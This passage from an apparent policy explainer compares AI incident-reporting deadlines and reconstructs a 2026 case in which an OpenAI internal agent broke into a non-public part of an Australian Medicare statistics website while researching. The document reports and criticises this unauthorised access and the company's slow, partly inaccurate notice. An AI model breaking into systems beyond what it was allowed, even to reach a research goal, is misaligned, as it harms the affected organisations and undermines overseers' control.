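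| California, SB 53 | State emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | State financial services department | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or determines that one occurred |

The last entry is imprecise because descriptions of New York's rule differ. In the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the reporting deadline ran from when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had happened. When the governor signed the law, her office said the deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The bill's version is stricter, because a developer can have good reason to suspect an incident weeks before formally determining that one occurred.

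None of these reporting periods starts when the harm occurs. Suppose a monitor correctly flags a serious incident on 1 March, an operator closes the alert as a false alarm, and a victim's lawyer calls the company on 22 March. The company could argue that it became aware of the incident on 22 March, while a regulator could argue that it became aware on 1 March, through the alert. If the company's view prevails, automation bias will have delayed both the response and the reporting deadline.

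Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also favour developers that never search their agents' records, because they will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring monitoring as well as reporting. A stronger rule would start the deadline when a competent company should have known of the incident, though regulators and companies would then argue about what a competent company would have noticed.

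### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent ran on an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of the company's public products. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the service. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

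Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site |
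| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security team sees the email |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability is real |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States when it happened.

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest. It found the breach while searching earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after the company had documented it.

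A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, and only earlier detection could have shortened the delay much further.

The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government server and the server's owner didn't. Anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it during that time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

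The delay didn't make the notice accurate. According to the email, there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement later that month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also apologised in the statement and admitted that it should have handled its response better. A short warning in August, with corrections to follow, would have been more useful to the agency. Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete first report for this reason.

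None of the rules in the deadline table clearly required OpenAI to report this breach. California's law covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The breach probably met none of those conditions. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest match, but it is unclear whether the code would cover an internal model that broke into an Australian website. Even where these rules apply, the developer reports to a regulator, which wouldn't necessarily pass the report on to Services Australia.

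Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. The law would do more good if it also required developers to search for incidents, because searching is expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its records, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

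The law should also require developers to contact the affected organisation directly, through a channel that someone is watching. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, which the security team checked once a day. The message went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.
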